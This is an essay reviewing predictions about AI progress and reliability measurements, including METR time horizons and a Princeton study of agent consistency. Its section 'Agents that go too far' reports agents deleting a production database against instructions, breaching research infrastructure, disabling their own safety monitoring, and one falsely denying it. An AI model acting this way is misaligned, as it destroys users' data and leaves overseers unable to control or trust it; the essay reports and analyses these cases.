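The table adds some forecasts from *2025 in AI predictions*, which scored claims about that year.

| Who and when | Kind | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, February 2020 | Capability, reliability | Without structured internal models, AI will "forever resemble GPT-2" | Far fewer blunders, but still inconsistent | Mixed |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Capability | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Models complete far longer tasks | Wrong |
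| Marcus, October 2023 | Method | Language models alone never learn multiplication | Tools avoid the problem in practice | Open |
| Marcus, July 2024 | Business | The bubble begins to burst within 12 months | No collapse | Wrong |
| Marcus, July 2024 | Reliability | Generative AI's unreliability "can never be solved" | Smaller, but not solved | Holding |
| Marcus, 2024, by his own account | Method | Formal checking will help mathematics more than other fields | Progress is strongest where software can check answers | Right so far |
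| Marcus, 2025 | Capability | No system does more than four of the ten bet tasks by the end of 2025 | Most still looked out of reach | Probably right |
| Suleyman, June 2023 | Reliability | Hallucinations "largely eliminated by 2025" | Still common | Wrong, unless 20% errors are acceptable |
| Crovitz, for 2024 | Reliability | Models begin to stop making things up | Still common in 2025 | Too early |
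| Former Google researcher, April 2024 | Reliability | Hallucinations solvable within a year | Still common in June 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk, for 2025 | Capability | AI is probably smarter than any single human | Very uneven abilities | Wrong |
| Aidan McLau, for 2025 | Capability | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize problem | Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 | Too early |
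| Brundage, December 2024 | Capability | AI does eight of the ten bet tasks by the end of 2027 | Good evidence on some | Open |
| Nielsen, February 2025 | Method | Hallucinations decline as models grow | Some rates fell, but not in line with size | Mixed |

Marcus's clearest mistakes were about capability and business, while most of the optimists' mistakes were about how soon models would become reliable. Forecasts about method are the least settled, though they matter most to the case for symbols. The list is not a random sample, so counting verdicts would not show who is the better forecaster.

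People who follow the measurements closely have also underestimated capability. *Hurtling through 2026*, from Planned Obsolescence, is by a forecaster who published predictions for the year in mid-January and by early March thought the one about software tasks was clearly too cautious.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80%

METR measures capability and reliability on the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

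P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success rate on the curve is 80%.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, but only 25 minutes at 80%. For o3, they were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore grew by about half between the two models and the 80% horizon by a quarter.

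GPT-5's two figures imply that k is about 0.8. On the same curve, the task length for 99% success would be roughly half a minute. That is only an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Still, someone who needs the right result every time can learn little from the claim that a model "can do two-hour tasks".

Some failures recur on every attempt. Of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. Retrying can help only with the last group. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, was also inconsistent on longer tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, it solved 14 of 19 tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

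METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so reliability on tasks of a given length has improved a lot, contrary to any claim that it has stood still. But the exact numbers are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks alone can make a horizon estimate wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking thirty. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

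Real work is also messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's time horizons with data on how AI performs inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that progress remained exponential on some of these tasks but that models were weaker where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. These results fit Marcus's prediction about formal checking, but they also fit the simpler explanation that training by trial and reward works best when a program can score the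 answers.

### Doing it again

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested reliability more directly. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and using files. The second, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had no known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

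Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely than before, but on GAIA it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

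Part of this result depends on how the researchers define consistency. If an agent succeeds in a proportion p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

| Successes in five attempts | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 |

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score of 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36, although most users would prefer the second. The definition is reasonable because predictable failure is easier to plan for, but it makes progress look slower than users might think it is. It may also help explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones.

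The simplest measure of the gap avoids this problem. It compares an agent's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts with its chance of succeeding in all five. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap of this kind in every model they tested.

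Princeton's *Key Findings* concludes that scaling alone will not solve the problem. The study can't quite establish that, since the models differed in much more than size. But it is some evidence against the idea that ordinary tools are enough. All of the agents had tools, and those on GAIA could run code, so they were neurosymbolic by Marcus's definition, yet they were still unreliable.

### Agents that go too far

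Some failures have little to do with whether an agent can carry out a task. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to one of the company's reports, about a breach of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July during tests of hacking ability. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it.

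A lack of symbols does not easily explain these cases. Breaking into a computer system takes a long series of correct steps, and the agents had conventional software to help them. They failed by pursuing a goal beyond what people had authorised, which suggests the problem lay in their aims and training.

A test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* supports this explanation. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI presents the change as an improvement in alignment and in understanding what users intend, not as the result of a new rule-based component. A score of 0% doesn't rule out violations, though, because a model with none in 100 trials could still have a true rate as high as 3%.

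A shield that blocks forbidden commands can still limit the damage, but it has to be out of the agent's reach, as the cases of weakened monitoring show. Symbols can also help with the most common violation on τ-bench, which was charging or refunding the wrong amount, because software can calculate a refund exactly if the agent has identified the right booking and policy.

### Why it is hard to say what helped

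Between 2022 and 2026, models grew larger, learned to reason at length before answering, and gained access to tools. A comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-6 Astra therefore reflects all three changes, and both sides can cite the improvement as evidence for their view.

Even a complete set of measurements may not divide the credit neatly. Suppose an old and a new model get these scores:

| | Without tools | With tools |
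|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 60% |
| New model | 70% | 90% |

The total gain is 70 points. If the developers add tools first, the tools contribute 40 points and the new model contributes 30. If they replace the model first, the new model contributes 50 points and the tools contribute 20. Both accounts are correct, because tools help most when the model is weak at what the tools do.

On ARC-AGI-3, the Schema harness greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored even higher without it. The tests were not identical, but added structure and a different model evidently produced very similar gains.

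The most useful comparisons keep the model fixed. Examples are the Schema result, GPT-4's scores on logic puzzles with and without a solver, and xAI's graph of Grok 4 with and without tools. They show that symbolic tools can help a great deal, but not always.

Other tests measure what the network can do without help. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes 37 sets of questions that models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. In 31 of them, the network had to produce the answer in a single pass, so it could not call a tool. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, while GPT-5.5 reached that level on four. At least some of the recent progress is therefore in the networks themselves.

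However, these comparisons mostly measure accuracy. To find out whether symbols bring reliability, researchers would have to test the same model with and without its tools, repeating each task many times with reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only one arrangement of tools for each set of tasks, and Humanity's First Exam tested models only without tools. Researchers could complete the comparison by rerunning the exam with a Python interpreter, or GAIA without one.
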